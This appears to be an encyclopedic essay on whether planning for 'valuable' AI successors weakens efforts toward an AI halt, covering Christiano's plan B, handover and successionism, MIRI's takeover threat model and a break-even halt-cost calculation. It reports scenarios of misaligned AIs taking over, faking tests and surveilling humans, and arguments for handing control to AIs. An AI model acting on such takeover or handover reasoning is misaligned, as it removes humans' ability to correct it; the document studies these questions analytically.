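# Defeatism and moral hazard objections to planning for valuable AI successors

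## What fallback planning is and what its critics object to

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), fallback planning is work people do now to make a loss of control less bad, although they would prefer to prevent it. Loss of control means that AI systems decide the future and humans can no longer correct or stop them. Much of the planning, and most of the argument about it, concerns valuable successors, meaning an AI or population of AIs whose rule after a loss of control would still contain much of moral worth. Critics say that planning for such successors makes a loss of control more likely.

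### Alignment, a halt and deep pessimism

The worry that humans will lose control to AI rests on few premises. Kulveit (2025) writes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that if we picture minds much more powerful than our own, it is hard to see why humans would stay in charge, or why the future would by default reflect human values.

People could lose control of AI without any revolt. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in a 2018 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and gives a reason that nobody can follow. Its owners can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse to let the AI do anything they don't understand and fall behind competitors who allow it. Christiano thought this kind of competition accounted for most of the danger, and guessed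 that the problem might be a third as large without it.

One way out is alignment, which Christiano defines as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. This is hard even though engineers write the code and choose the training, because the easy targets to train for are things like profit, website visits, or presses of an approval button. A system can become extremely good at increasing these without trying to achieve what people wanted from them.

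The other way out is an enforced international halt to building AI more capable than humans. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Being Against Handoverism* that every plan he knows of for keeping AIs from taking charge is at least as doomed as letting them take charge, except not building superintelligent AI.

Deep pessimism is the belief that researchers probably won't solve alignment in time and governments probably won't secure a halt. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the other. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and who had given up on a halt but still hoped for a benevolent AI. He said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die.

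A fallback planner needs to think only that both ways of avoiding a bad outcome might fail, which does not require deep pessimism. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, states the hope that powerful AI will be safe and aligned before presenting its backup plans.

### Christiano's essay

The idea of a valuable successor owes much to Christiano's 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?" He imagines AI systems built by humans spreading through the universe and achieving their goals. This could be good because the AIs want what humans want, or because what they do is valuable even though they want something else. Christiano spent most of his time on alignment, and called a good but unaligned AI a plausible plan B.

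Christiano defines a good successor as an AI he would rather give control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, that gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. An AI half as good as humanity would be well below this threshold. In the interview, Christiano said that avoiding such an AI would still be half as important as avoiding extinction, and that a factor of two would not decide anything. "Valuable successor" is a looser term that includes AIs that don't meet his standard but would still produce a good deal of value.

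Christiano also guessed that unaligned AI in general, by flourishing on its own terms, might recover 25% of the expected value that humanity loses by building it. He allowed that more thought could take the figure down to zero or up past 90%. He was asking mostly about the other stars and galaxies and set aside what would happen to people on Earth, so an AI could pass his test and still be a disaster for everyone now alive.

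Christiano uses a comparison with aliens to explain why an AI that does not do what its makers want might still be good. He would hesitate to see the people of Earth wrong the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons that he dislikes one country wronging another, and an AI that humans cannot align is a bit like an alien civilisation whose birth they control. To make the likeness exact, he imagines engineers simulating a planet like the early Earth and letting evolution run until it produces an intelligent species. That species will want different things from humans, but it came out of the same process. Someone behind a veil of ignorance, who did not yet know which of the two species they would belong to, would have no reason to favour either.

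He then adds a condition to the case. The engineers run many such planets, and hand over their own world only to a civilisation that would hand over its world on the same terms. If every cooperative civilisation follows this rule, they swap worlds, so the same mix of values governs the same worlds as before, and nobody has run the 10% risk of extinction. A civilisation that would take another's world but keep its own fails the test and is not given one.

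Christiano calls the scheme hideously intractable and insane. He meant it only as an existence proof for colleagues in alignment who assumed that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. The proof works if one accepts the veil of ignorance. It offers very little reassurance about the AIs that companies train, because their training is nothing like rerunning evolution on a second Earth, which Christiano himself said nobody could do exactly.

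In Christiano's sense, an AI is aligned if it tries to do what the people it works for want. A kind species from a simulation doesn't fit this definition, because it pursues its own goals without human direction. If the result is good, that is due to how the species came about. A reader may still feel that the species is aligned in every way that matters, but this disagreement is partly about what the word "aligned" means.

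Christiano was equally critical of the opposite view, that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. People who hold this view usually make an exception for the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, but say that no real AI would want anything so dull. Christiano attributed their confidence to a comparison of AIs with children, and wrote that corporations fit just as well. Instead of automated children making strange art among the stars, one could imagine an automated PepsiCo there, maximising something distantly related to profit. He thought neither comparison was accurate, but the corporate one shows that the optimistic view needs an argument, and he knew of no law by which greater intelligence brings greater goodness.

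Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues in the other direction. He suspects that the paperclip maximiser is a stereotype that explains much of why people in effective altruism (a movement devoted to doing the most good) expect so little value from unaligned AI. He bases this on a Twitter poll, which can be evidence about why people hold a belief but not about what AIs will want.

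Part of the trouble comes from confusing two questions: whether an AI has experiences that people ought to care about, and whether the world would go well if the AI got its way. An AI might suffer, and so deserve decent treatment, but still want things that would waste the universe. Christiano, who cares about the welfare of AIs, worried that compassionate people would move from wanting to treat an AI well to letting it decide what happens.

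He expected the slide to get easier, because developers can train AIs to be likeable. He wrote that it is easy to imagine an AI as indifferent as PepsiCo but better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubts it looks like a moral monster. In the interview, he added that AIs that want "random garbage" might plead eloquently for liberty and property, and would be the most effective lobbyists in the argument. He held these as "40% views", not 80% ones. He also saw the opposite danger, that humans are quite capable of being terrible to creatures that deserve their sympathy, and he hoped somebody would work out the right answer before the question became politically charged.

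Christiano, who proposed plan B, also admitted to being a bit scared of the topic because it seems to let people hope for the best without any real justification. Critics now make a similar objection. Even with a recipe for an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, he would strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would let people keep thinking and change their minds, while giving the universe to anything else is final. He still called the question of which AIs make good successors his best guess for the highest-impact question in moral philosophy, since it was urgent and hardly anyone had worked on it.

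### What fallback planners would work on

Most of the proposed work concerns dispositions, traits that an AI might have even if its makers fail to keep it under control. Forethought would like a misaligned AI to be free of spite, meaning that it places no value on frustrating what others want. Other traits would help it settle with rivals of similar power. An AI that values a second galaxy less than the first has less to gain from fighting over it, and under some theories of rational choice, an agent has reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does. Another proposed trait is some concern for humans getting what they want by their own lights. Even slight concern might be enough, because the solar system is a negligible share of what an AI could reach, and an AI with other plans for nearly everything could still leave humanity a small utopia. The proposals also include a disposition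 to reflect on ethics, so that the AI takes moral arguments seriously and sometimes changes its aims because of them.

Researchers would use philosophy to decide which traits to want, and run experiments to learn how training data, prompts and training methods shape a model's personality. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and deploy the one that tests best. Forethought, in discussing AIs that people might have moral reasons to empower, adds that all such schemes would be significantly worse than building AI that is aligned and open to correction.

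### Fallback planning, handover and successionism

People often conflate three positions in public debate. A fallback planner wants to prevent an AI takeover but, if that fails, would rather the AI that takes over not be spiteful. A supporter of handover thinks we should let AIs make most high-stakes decisions once they have passed demanding tests. A successionist thinks it would be fine, maybe even good, if AI replaced us.

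Handover is a deliberate transfer of high-stakes decisions from humans to AIs that people judge trustworthy. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for it in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, reasoning that AIs could become more virtuous and intelligent than people and could decide fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. Mostly critics use the term "handoverists" for supporters. Williams (2026), for example, used it in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, part of a dispute over whether it applies to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic.

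*Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) separates handing off trust from handing off decisions, and points out that either can happen without the other. A firm whose AI writes all its security code has handed off a lot of trust, even if people still make every decision. A full handover involves both. Somebody chooses it, but if humans cannot take it back, it ends in the same state as a loss of control.

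Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label is too narrow because it leaves out people who reject rule by AI but want enhanced or uploaded versions of themselves to displace biological humans. Accelerationism, by contrast, is the view that AI development should go faster, with few restraints. Someone can support faster development for the sake of economic growth and expect humans to stay in charge.

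If offered an effective halt, fallback planners would accept it with relief, while committed successionists would refuse it. Supporters of handover are harder to predict. They might welcome time for AIs to pass the tests, but Bentham's Bulldog is already somewhat worried that short-term action against handover makes it less likely ever to happen.

Fallback planning, support for handover and successionism are easily confused because they differ more in their aims than in their activities. For example, Bentham's Bulldog has published criteria for AIs to meet before a handover. They include strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, an aptitude for philosophy, willingness to revise their values, stable preferences, enough intelligence for the decisions in question, and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work such as running a company. A supporter of handover treats these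 criteria as requirements. A fallback planner can use them as targets for the case where the requirements were not met and a scheming AI took power. That AI might still be open to moral argument, which could make it much better than one that is not. A successionist can cite the same list as evidence that a worthy heir can be defined, and argue that an AI which meets the criteria has a claim to inherit. The positions also overlap institutionally, since Forethought published the backup plans and later hosted the case for handover as a personal guest post.

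### The objections and the reply

Critics object to fallback planning on three grounds. The first is that people will do less to prevent a loss of control if it looks less terrible. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when insurance or other people bear some of the loss. The second objection, defeatism, is that onlookers will see preparation for failure as a sign of surrender and stop pressing for a halt, which makes failure more likely. The third is that careful research on which AIs would make good successors lends respectability to people who want humanity replaced.

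These are all causal claims, and each is a reason to think fallback planning lowers the probability of a halt. The size of that drop, called the halt cost and written ε, could be large, too small to notice, or zero.

Fallback planners reply that they are only being prudent. Alignment and a halt could both fail, and some AIs would then leave a far better world than others, so a little work now on getting one of the better ones is worth doing.

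## The prudence argument and the point at which it fails

Fallback planners who call their work ordinary prudence rely on five premises:

1. Governments may fail to secure a halt.
2. Humans may then lose control of AI.
3. Some losses of control would leave a far better world than others.
4. Work done now can make the better ones likelier.
5. The work does little to lower the chance of a halt.

Planners and most of their critics accept the first two. The other three are matters of degree, so someone can accept all five and still think planning is a mistake. They might think, for instance, that it would improve the outcome very slightly but do slightly more harm to the chances of a halt. The argument needs at least rough estimates of these effects to settle whether planning is worthwhile.

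### The prospects of a halt in late 2026

In 2026 some of the calls for a slowdown came from the companies building the most advanced AI. On 4 June Anthropic suggested a global pause on the most powerful systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) reports that the company said a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company said a pause would work only if major companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, stopped at the same time under rules that everyone could verify.

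In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, asked the industry to slow down. Two days later President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Later that month US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Trump responded on 26 September that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to what he called "hoaxes", including global warming, and said he would rather not work with China on the technology because the US was leading by a lot (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

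The two governments did agree that week to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The arrangement is modest. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two sides will share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Neither has committed to slowing down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

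Journalists were not hopeful about anything bigger. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that getting companies and countries to slow the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expected neither major safety legislation nor global cooperation before major incidents occur. That forecast leaves room for a sudden change, and if a disaster made a halt possible, the outcome might depend on how many people were ready to press for one.

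The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for a halt, thinks governments can still achieve one. MIRI's *The Problem* calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and tight control of whatever is needed to build it. As a first step, governments would create an "off switch". They would find out who is doing advanced AI work, track the hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who gives the order to stop. MIRI hopes the off switch will attract broader support than a ban because it would also help with smaller accidents.

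But MIRI also admits that clear evidence of danger might not produce the political will to stop, and Yudkowsky, its co-founder, was more pessimistic in his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity". So the critics accept that a halt may fail, but they object to treating its chance of success as something to forecast, like the chance of rain, because it depends partly on what people who worry about AI choose to do.

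### Losing control if there is no halt

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. MIRI also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who said in 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%, and on another occasion suggested 10% over 20 years as a reasonable figure to give governments. These estimates are judgements and differ widely, but any of them is high enough to support the premise, which requires only that a loss of control be a serious possibility.

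The best argument against the premise is that engineers made today's models useful by trial and error and may be able to continue this way. MIRI agrees that this method worked for current systems but thinks it fails with superintelligence, because some mistakes would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from them.

If the engineers are right that a loss of control is less likely, planning and a halt would both do less good. These two effects can cancel out, as the algebra below shows, so the case for planning doesn't necessarily weaken.

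### How much takeovers differ in value

In his list of backup plans, published by Forethought, Lukas Finnveden gives several reasons to prefer some misaligned AIs to others. One concerns a period when AIs have escaped human control and have a credible chance of taking over, but people might still stop them. An AI disposed to bargain could then reach a settlement that leaves both sides better off than a conflict would.

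Another reason concerns whether an AI with the resources to leave humanity a small utopia would do so. Finnveden thinks this is reasonably likely as part of a trade with distant civilisations, an idea that depends on contested theories of rational choice. The trade is less likely if the AI would have to give up a lot to be kind, as it would if it wanted to harm people or cared intensely about what happens on Earth in the next few years. He also suggests that an AI with a sense of justice might be better disposed towards people who had taken the welfare of AIs seriously.

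MIRI expects an AI with the wrong goals to have reasons to get rid of people even if it feels no malice. It says that humans could threaten the AI by building a rival superintelligence, and that an AI rapidly expanding its machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat. Finnveden answers the first worry by proposing a surveillance system that stops humans from competing, which he thinks an AI could build with few resources and without interfering much with human happiness. That would be enough only for an AI that cares at least slightly whether people live, because an AI that does not care at all has a reason not to spend even negligible resources on such a system.

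People also disagree about what a small utopia is worth, even if they agree on exactly what an AI would do. If value is spread across everything a civilisation could do with the reachable universe, a takeover that leaves humanity only the solar system loses nearly all of it. For someone who cares mainly about the people now alive and their children, the same takeover could save nearly everything that matters.

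The strongest denial that some AI takeovers would be much better than others comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares also works at MIRI. They care about minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours, so their argument does not rely on loyalty to the human species. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, but they expect an AI built on the present path to produce a future that is horrifying by these broad standards.

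They give three reasons. A superintelligence might have no experiences at all. Even if it had them, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. Most possible minds also do not care whether other kinds of minds get to live as they like, so a typical AI would take the resources that any other civilisation, including an alien one, would need.

Soares illustrates this with a parable about an engineer who is relieved to think that an AI's values will be complex. The AI burns humanity and then young alien civilisations for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches, in which no two utterances are alike. The AI never had feelings, and it took itself apart long ago because that was the efficient way to produce more shows. The parable is a good answer to anyone who takes complexity as a sign of value, but it isn't evidence of how often real training would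 lead to such an outcome.

MIRI argues that not knowing what a superintelligence will want doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, because most possible goals would turn out badly, just as most lottery tickets lose. This would be decisive if developers drew goals at random, but they train models on human writing and human ratings, so the dispute is over how much human concern survives training. MIRI thinks very little will. It compares training with natural selection, which favoured good nutrition but produced humans who love sugar and fat, a taste that helped them eat well before junk food existed but not after.

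Christiano is much more optimistic, guessing that unaligned AI might recover a quarter of the value that humanity loses. But a high average does not by itself support planning, which is useful only if some misaligned AIs would be much better than others. If every misaligned AI recovered exactly a quarter, it would make no difference which one took over.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that we are "radically ill-equipped today to choose healthy seeds" for the universe's long-term future, which implies that a good successor is possible. They object that a hurried civilisation will almost certainly fail to choose one. This objection concerns the odds, and what people can do about them, more than the worth of the best outcome.

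### Whether work now can change which AI takes over

Finnveden's case for trying is that developers might fail to make an AI safe but still succeed in giving it other good traits. Safety may require corrigibility, meaning that the AI lets people correct it, and this could be a very unnatural trait to produce in a capable mind. Lack of spite, or some desire for humans to do well by their own standards, need not be as hard to produce. He thinks such traits could plausibly be common under some kinds of training. He is more sceptical of attempts to give AIs a large share of human values, because these are so complicated that anyone able to do it could probably have made the AI safe.

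Experiments could test some of this. For example, spite may be more likely in AIs that train only on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss. Researchers could give these AIs, and others that also trained on cooperative games, the same dilemmas with varied payoffs and compare their choices. Finnveden cites earlier work by Perez and colleagues, who measured how language models' inclinations changed with model size and with training on human ratings. He would like studies that vary more of the training and set neighbouring traits against each other, such as being nice and being cooperative.

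Nobody can test the AI's behaviour in the situation where it matters most, a world in which humans have lost control. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can make a model behave well in the cases its developers show it, but they cannot easily show it that world. Finnveden suspects that large changes to a model's design or early training would affect it more deeply than fine-tuning, which may fix only the cases people can check. His last resort is to train several models and deploy the one that tests best, but the models might work out what the tests are for and fake the answers. He calls this a hail-mary effort with a large probability of failing.

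MIRI makes a similar but much more forceful objection to alignment in general. It compares today's methods to training a tiger not to eat you, which does not make the tiger share your desire to survive. On testing, it argues that you learn nothing about whether a person would abuse great power by watching them hold power in a board game when they know you are watching. If this is right, the objection applies to preventing spite in an AI as much as to instilling obedience, and planners have no more control over the result than anybody else.

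The premises are therefore in tension. Somebody who expects alignment to fail because no one knows how to put any particular goal into an AI should also expect planning to fail. A deep pessimist who still favors planning needs a different explanation for why alignment fails, such as that corrigibility is unusually hard, or that companies won't take enough care over the difficult parts but would accept an easy change to their training data. Finnveden gives the first kind of explanation. It is coherent, but nobody has yet observed the traits he has in mind surviving in an AI capable of taking over.

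### The break-even halt cost

The remaining question is how much this planning would reduce the chance of a halt. The effect may be small, because most of the proposed work is remote from the people who would decide. An experiment on spite and zero-sum games is unlikely to come up at a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, and Trump's stated reasons for refusing a slowdown were that America is ahead of China and that the danger is a hoax. But politicians' reasons change, and a halt would need years of pressure from the small community that takes loss of control seriously, which includes the planners. Research on other fallback plans gives some indirect evidence about the size of the effect, but we also need to know how small it would have to be for the prudence argument to hold.

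Let a halt be worth 1, a bad takeover 0 and a valuable successor g. Let p be the chance of a halt if nobody does any fallback planning, and q the chance that a takeover, if there is one, puts a valuable successor in charge. To begin with, assume that a takeover happens whenever a halt fails. The expected value of the future without planning is then:

p + (1 − p)qg

Planning raises q by an amount d and lowers p by the halt cost ε, which gives:

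(p − ε) + (1 − p + ε)(q + d)g

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves the net benefit of planning:

(1 − p)dg − ε(1 − (q + d)g)

The first part is the gain. It comes from the worlds that would have had no halt anyway, where a valuable successor is now more likely. The second part is the loss. It comes from the worlds that would have had a halt and now get a takeover, which is worth (q + d)g on average instead of 1. Planning pays only if the gain is larger, which means:

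ε < (1 − p)dg / (1 − (q + d)g)

The right-hand side is the break-even reduction in the chance of a halt. If p = 0.1, q = 0.1, d = 0.05 and g = 0.5, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0225, the denominator is 1 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925, and the limit is about 0.024. Planning is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a halt by less than about 2.4 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8%.

The table gives the limit for some other inputs, with q fixed at 0.1. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. The news from late 2026 supports a low p, but not any particular number.

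| Case | p | d | g | Value of a bad takeover | Break-even halt cost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 |
| A successor is worth little | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Planning shifts little | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A halt is as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| A bad takeover is worse than nothing | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −1 | 3.8 |
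| Worse than nothing, and a successor is worth little | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1 | 2.6 |

The limit depends most on the product dg, which is what planning adds to the average value of a takeover. If dg falls to a tenth of its value, the limit falls to roughly a tenth too, and it makes little difference whether successors are worth less or planning has less influence. The starting case is generous, since d = 0.05 means that the work turns one takeover in twenty from worthless to half as good as a halt, which would be a remarkable achievement for a small field of research. On MIRI's view d is close to zero, so the limit is too, and almost any harm to a halt is too much.

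By contrast, q hardly matters. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts the limit in the starting case only from 2.4 points to 3.1. Arguments about whether the average misaligned AI would be good or bad are mostly about q, so they help little in deciding whether to plan.

A higher chance of a halt lowers the limit, because planning is useful only in worlds without one. The limit falls from 2.4 points when p is 0.1 to 1.4 points when p is 0.5, which is a large drop as a share of p. Planning can remove almost a quarter of the chance of a halt in the first case and still do as much good as harm, but less than 3% of it in the second. If p is below about 2.6%, with the other inputs as in the starting case, planning is worthwhile even if it removes every chance of a halt. This is why the dispute so often turns into one about whether a halt is realistic. Planners also have a reason to distrust their own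 pessimism, since a person who underestimates p will think almost any reduction in the chance of a halt acceptable.

Suppose now that a failed halt leads to a loss of control with probability c, and that otherwise developers align AI, which is as good as a halt. The gain from planning and the harm from losing a halt are then both multiplied by c, because each matters only if control is lost. The two cs cancel, so the limit does not change. An optimist and a pessimist about alignment can therefore agree on how much damage to the chances of a halt is too much, although the optimist will think less is at stake.

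### Takeovers that are worse than nothing

So far a bad takeover has been worth 0, like an empty universe. Some could be worse, for instance if a spiteful AI took over, or if AIs fought one another by threatening things their rivals care about. If a bad takeover is worth b, the condition becomes:

ε < (1 − p)d(g − b) / (1 − (q + d)g − (1 − q − d)b)

With b = −1, a bad takeover is as bad as a halt is good. Planning now gains 1.5 for each takeover it improves, three times the earlier 0.5, and loses about 1.78 for each halt it prevents, not quite twice the earlier 0.93. Because the gain grows by more than the loss, the limit rises from 2.4 points to 3.8.

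In the last row of the table, successors are worth only 0.05, and the limit is 0.23 points if a bad takeover is worth nothing and 2.6 points if it is worth −1. In the second case, nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding a terrible outcome rather than from the value of the successor. Someone could therefore agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that misaligned AIs will produce almost nothing of value and still have a reason to work on spite, provided they think the work can succeed and the alternative is often much worse than an empty universe. But the calculation applies b = −1 to every bad takeover, while MIRI usually describes an AI that is indifferent to people and kills them while doing something else. If only a few takeovers would be worse than nothing, the limit falls back towards 0.23 points.

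### A pause as time to work on AI values

Planning and a halt can help each other, although the formula, like the critics, treats them as rivals. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of a Forethought series about improving the futures in which humanity survives, one participant argued that many chances to improve those futures come during the transition to advanced AI, including early in it. Few people are working on these chances now, so some are lost for good with each month that passes without a pause.

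The participant said people could use a pause to work out how to make AIs better at philosophy, and to get companies to think about AIs that want to do good but are unsure what good is. They could also find ways to make such AIs safer for humans, and tell more people about the subject before development resumed. These proposals are broader than fallback planning because they are also meant for AIs that stay under control. But a planner who wants AIs to be open to moral argument needs much of the same research, and time to do it.

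One commenter in the thread agreed that a pause would help but disputed the timing. They thought a pause would be significantly more useful, plausibly ten times more, once AI was capable enough to help with the research, so they would choose an international pause in two years over one now. They called this view very tentative, said the world was very far from any pause, and supported efforts to bring one closer. They also saw some force in the worry that quibbling over the exact date could make a pause less likely.

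A temporary pause does not fit the formula exactly, because control might be lost after it ends, which makes a halt worth less than 1. If it were worth 0.5, the limit in the starting case would rise from 2.4 points to 5.3, because losing the halt would matter less. But if researchers used the pause to improve AI values, a later takeover would be better on average than one now, and a halt would regain some of its value. A planner who makes a pause less likely therefore also risks losing the years in which the planning could have been done properly.

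## Moral hazard: how a less terrible failure could weaken the will to stop

A planner can make a pause less likely without speaking against one. Critics worry that planning to make failure less terrible could weaken the will to stop, and they call this moral hazard, a term borrowed from insurance.

### Moral hazard, reallocation and risk compensation

Insurers already used the term "moral hazard" loosely in the nineteenth century. *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback* (Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues, 2021) quotes an 1885 writer who complained that it was a "jumble of ideas". Some used it to mean arson and others carelessness. Economists later settled on a definition: changes in behaviour that insurance causes or makes worse and that the insurer can't see. For example, an owner might skip expensive fire protection because he has insurance, even if he would never burn the building down.

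Much of the theory of moral hazard comes from health insurance. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1963 why the market did not offer complete cover, and Mark Pauly answered in 1968 that complete cover may be undesirable, because patients use more care when they pay less for it. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* quotes Pauly's view that this is "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Everyone who buys the insurance shares the cost of a patient's extra visits, so the patient has little reason to limit them. Econlib reports the economist Amy Finkelstein's conclusion that Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, raises annual medical spending by about 25%.

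People can also take less care for good reasons. If a disease becomes easy to treat, a country can spend less on preventing it, and everyone may be better off. Reynolds (2015), in *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, similarly argues that if deliberate interventions to cool the planet work, cutting emissions somewhat less could be a net benefit to people and the environment.

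Risk compensation is a separate effect, in which someone who gets safety equipment takes more risks and so loses part of the added safety. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, reserve the term for cases where the same person chooses both the protection and the risk. The classic example is a driver who trades some of his own seat belt's protection for a quicker journey. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence broadly consistent with American drivers taking more risks after the government began to regulate car safety.

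Risk compensation can also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as pedestrians. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some riskier driving, but much too little to cancel the benefit of the safety devices. When risk compensation does harm bystanders, it raises the same objection as moral hazard, which is that the person who chooses the risk does not bear all of it.

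AI developers can have incentives to take too much risk even without a fallback plan. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes races in which competing teams take risks that would be irresponsible from society's point of view. A fallback plan could make this worse, because outsiders would supply the protection while companies choose how much risk to take. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* uses "moral hazard" differently, to mean the temptation of people in charge of a powerful AI to use it for their own ends.

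### The risk a developer will accept

Suppose a developer values success at 1, stopping at S and failure at W, and that building AI fails with probability r. Building is then worth (1 − r) + rW on average. The developer builds if this is more than S, which means:

r < (1 − S) / (1 − W)

The right-hand side is the highest risk of failure the developer will tolerate. If S is 0.8, that limit is 20% when W is 0 and rises to 40% when W is 0.5.

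| Value of failure (W), with S = 0.8 | Highest tolerated risk |
|---|---|
| −1 | 10% |
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 80% |

The risk a developer will tolerate rises steeply as W approaches S, and once W exceeds S, the developer will build even if failure is certain. The tolerated risk also doubles when W rises from −1 to 0, so work that only prevents the worst outcomes, such as research on spite, can also lead a developer to accept more risk.

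Accepting more risk can be the right choice. Suppose the risk is 30% and everyone agrees that W is 0.5. Building is then worth 0.85 and stopping 0.8, so building is a sensible reallocation. Now suppose only the developer thinks W is 0.5, and everyone else thinks it is 0. For them building is worth 0.7, so they would rather the developer stopped. The developer builds anyway, and everyone else bears the loss. This is moral hazard, because the developer acts on a value of W that the other people at risk do not share.

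Fallback planners would have to achieve an enormous amount to raise W from 0 to 0.5, because the average takeover would have to become half as good as success. In the starting case of the break-even calculation, planning raised the chance of a valuable successor, worth 0.5, from 10% to 15%. That raises W from 0.05 to 0.075 and the tolerated risk from 21.1% to 21.6%. Only a developer whose risk estimate lies between those two percentages would change course.

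But developers act on what they believe. A developer who reads an optimistic essay and decides that the average takeover is a quarter as good as success will tolerate a 27% risk, even though the AI is no better than before. Overstated hopes could therefore do more damage than the research itself. The critics' warnings might add to the damage. Jebari and colleagues suspect that talk of moral hazard in climate policy encourages people to see two measures as substitutes when both are needed. Similarly, people who keep hearing that fallback plans make a halt seem less urgent may start to believe that a halt is less urgent.

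### Developers, governments, the public and safety researchers

The rule assumes that the danger ends when the developer stops. A company that stops alone usually leaves its rivals building, so failure is possible whether or not it builds. If the company thinks its rivals are as likely to fail as it is, W adds the same amount to both options and doesn't affect the decision. If it thinks it is safer than they are, a higher W gives it less reason to build. Suppose it puts its own risk at 20% and a rival's at 40%. Raising W by 0.5 adds 0.1 to the value of building, but 0.2 to the value of stopping while the rival builds.

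Competition may matter more to developers than how bad failure would be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simulated race with three levels of maximum private risk and found that being behind pushed them towards unsafe development. A company is more likely to think about W when deciding whether to support a halt for everyone, because its position could affect whether the halt happens.

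Governments can impose a halt, so the rule fits them better. But few officials would think it their job to value what AIs do with distant galaxies after their citizens are dead. Neither of Trump's stated reasons for refusing a slowdown depends on W. The claim that an AI would leave people alive and comfortable might tempt officials more, since governments value a living population.

The public would suffer most of the harm from a failure. People have little say over any one company, but politicians are more likely to act if voters are alarmed. Most people have probably never heard of valuable successors, and a promise that the universe will go well without humans is unlikely to calm them. The claim that AIs would be kind to humans might calm them, as it might calm officials.

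Safety researchers are the group most exposed to this moral hazard because they know the arguments, many of them care about the far future, and they can choose what to work on. If they come to think that a takeover might be fairly good, some may put less effort into preventing one, and officials would then hear fewer warnings. A researcher who spends a year researching spite also has a year less for the campaign for a halt. This ordinary tradeoff would exist even if the research changed nobody's mind about how bad failure is.

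### Who would take comfort in a valuable successor

Fallback planners can reply that their plans, unlike ordinary insurance, don't compensate the person who suffers the loss. A homeowner with fire insurance gets a new house, but someone killed by an AI gets nothing from its good character. A chief executive who expects to die along with everyone else therefore has the same selfish reason to avoid a takeover, however valuable the AI that follows is. A valuable successor comforts only people who value such successors impartially, regardless of who the successors are or what happens to humans.

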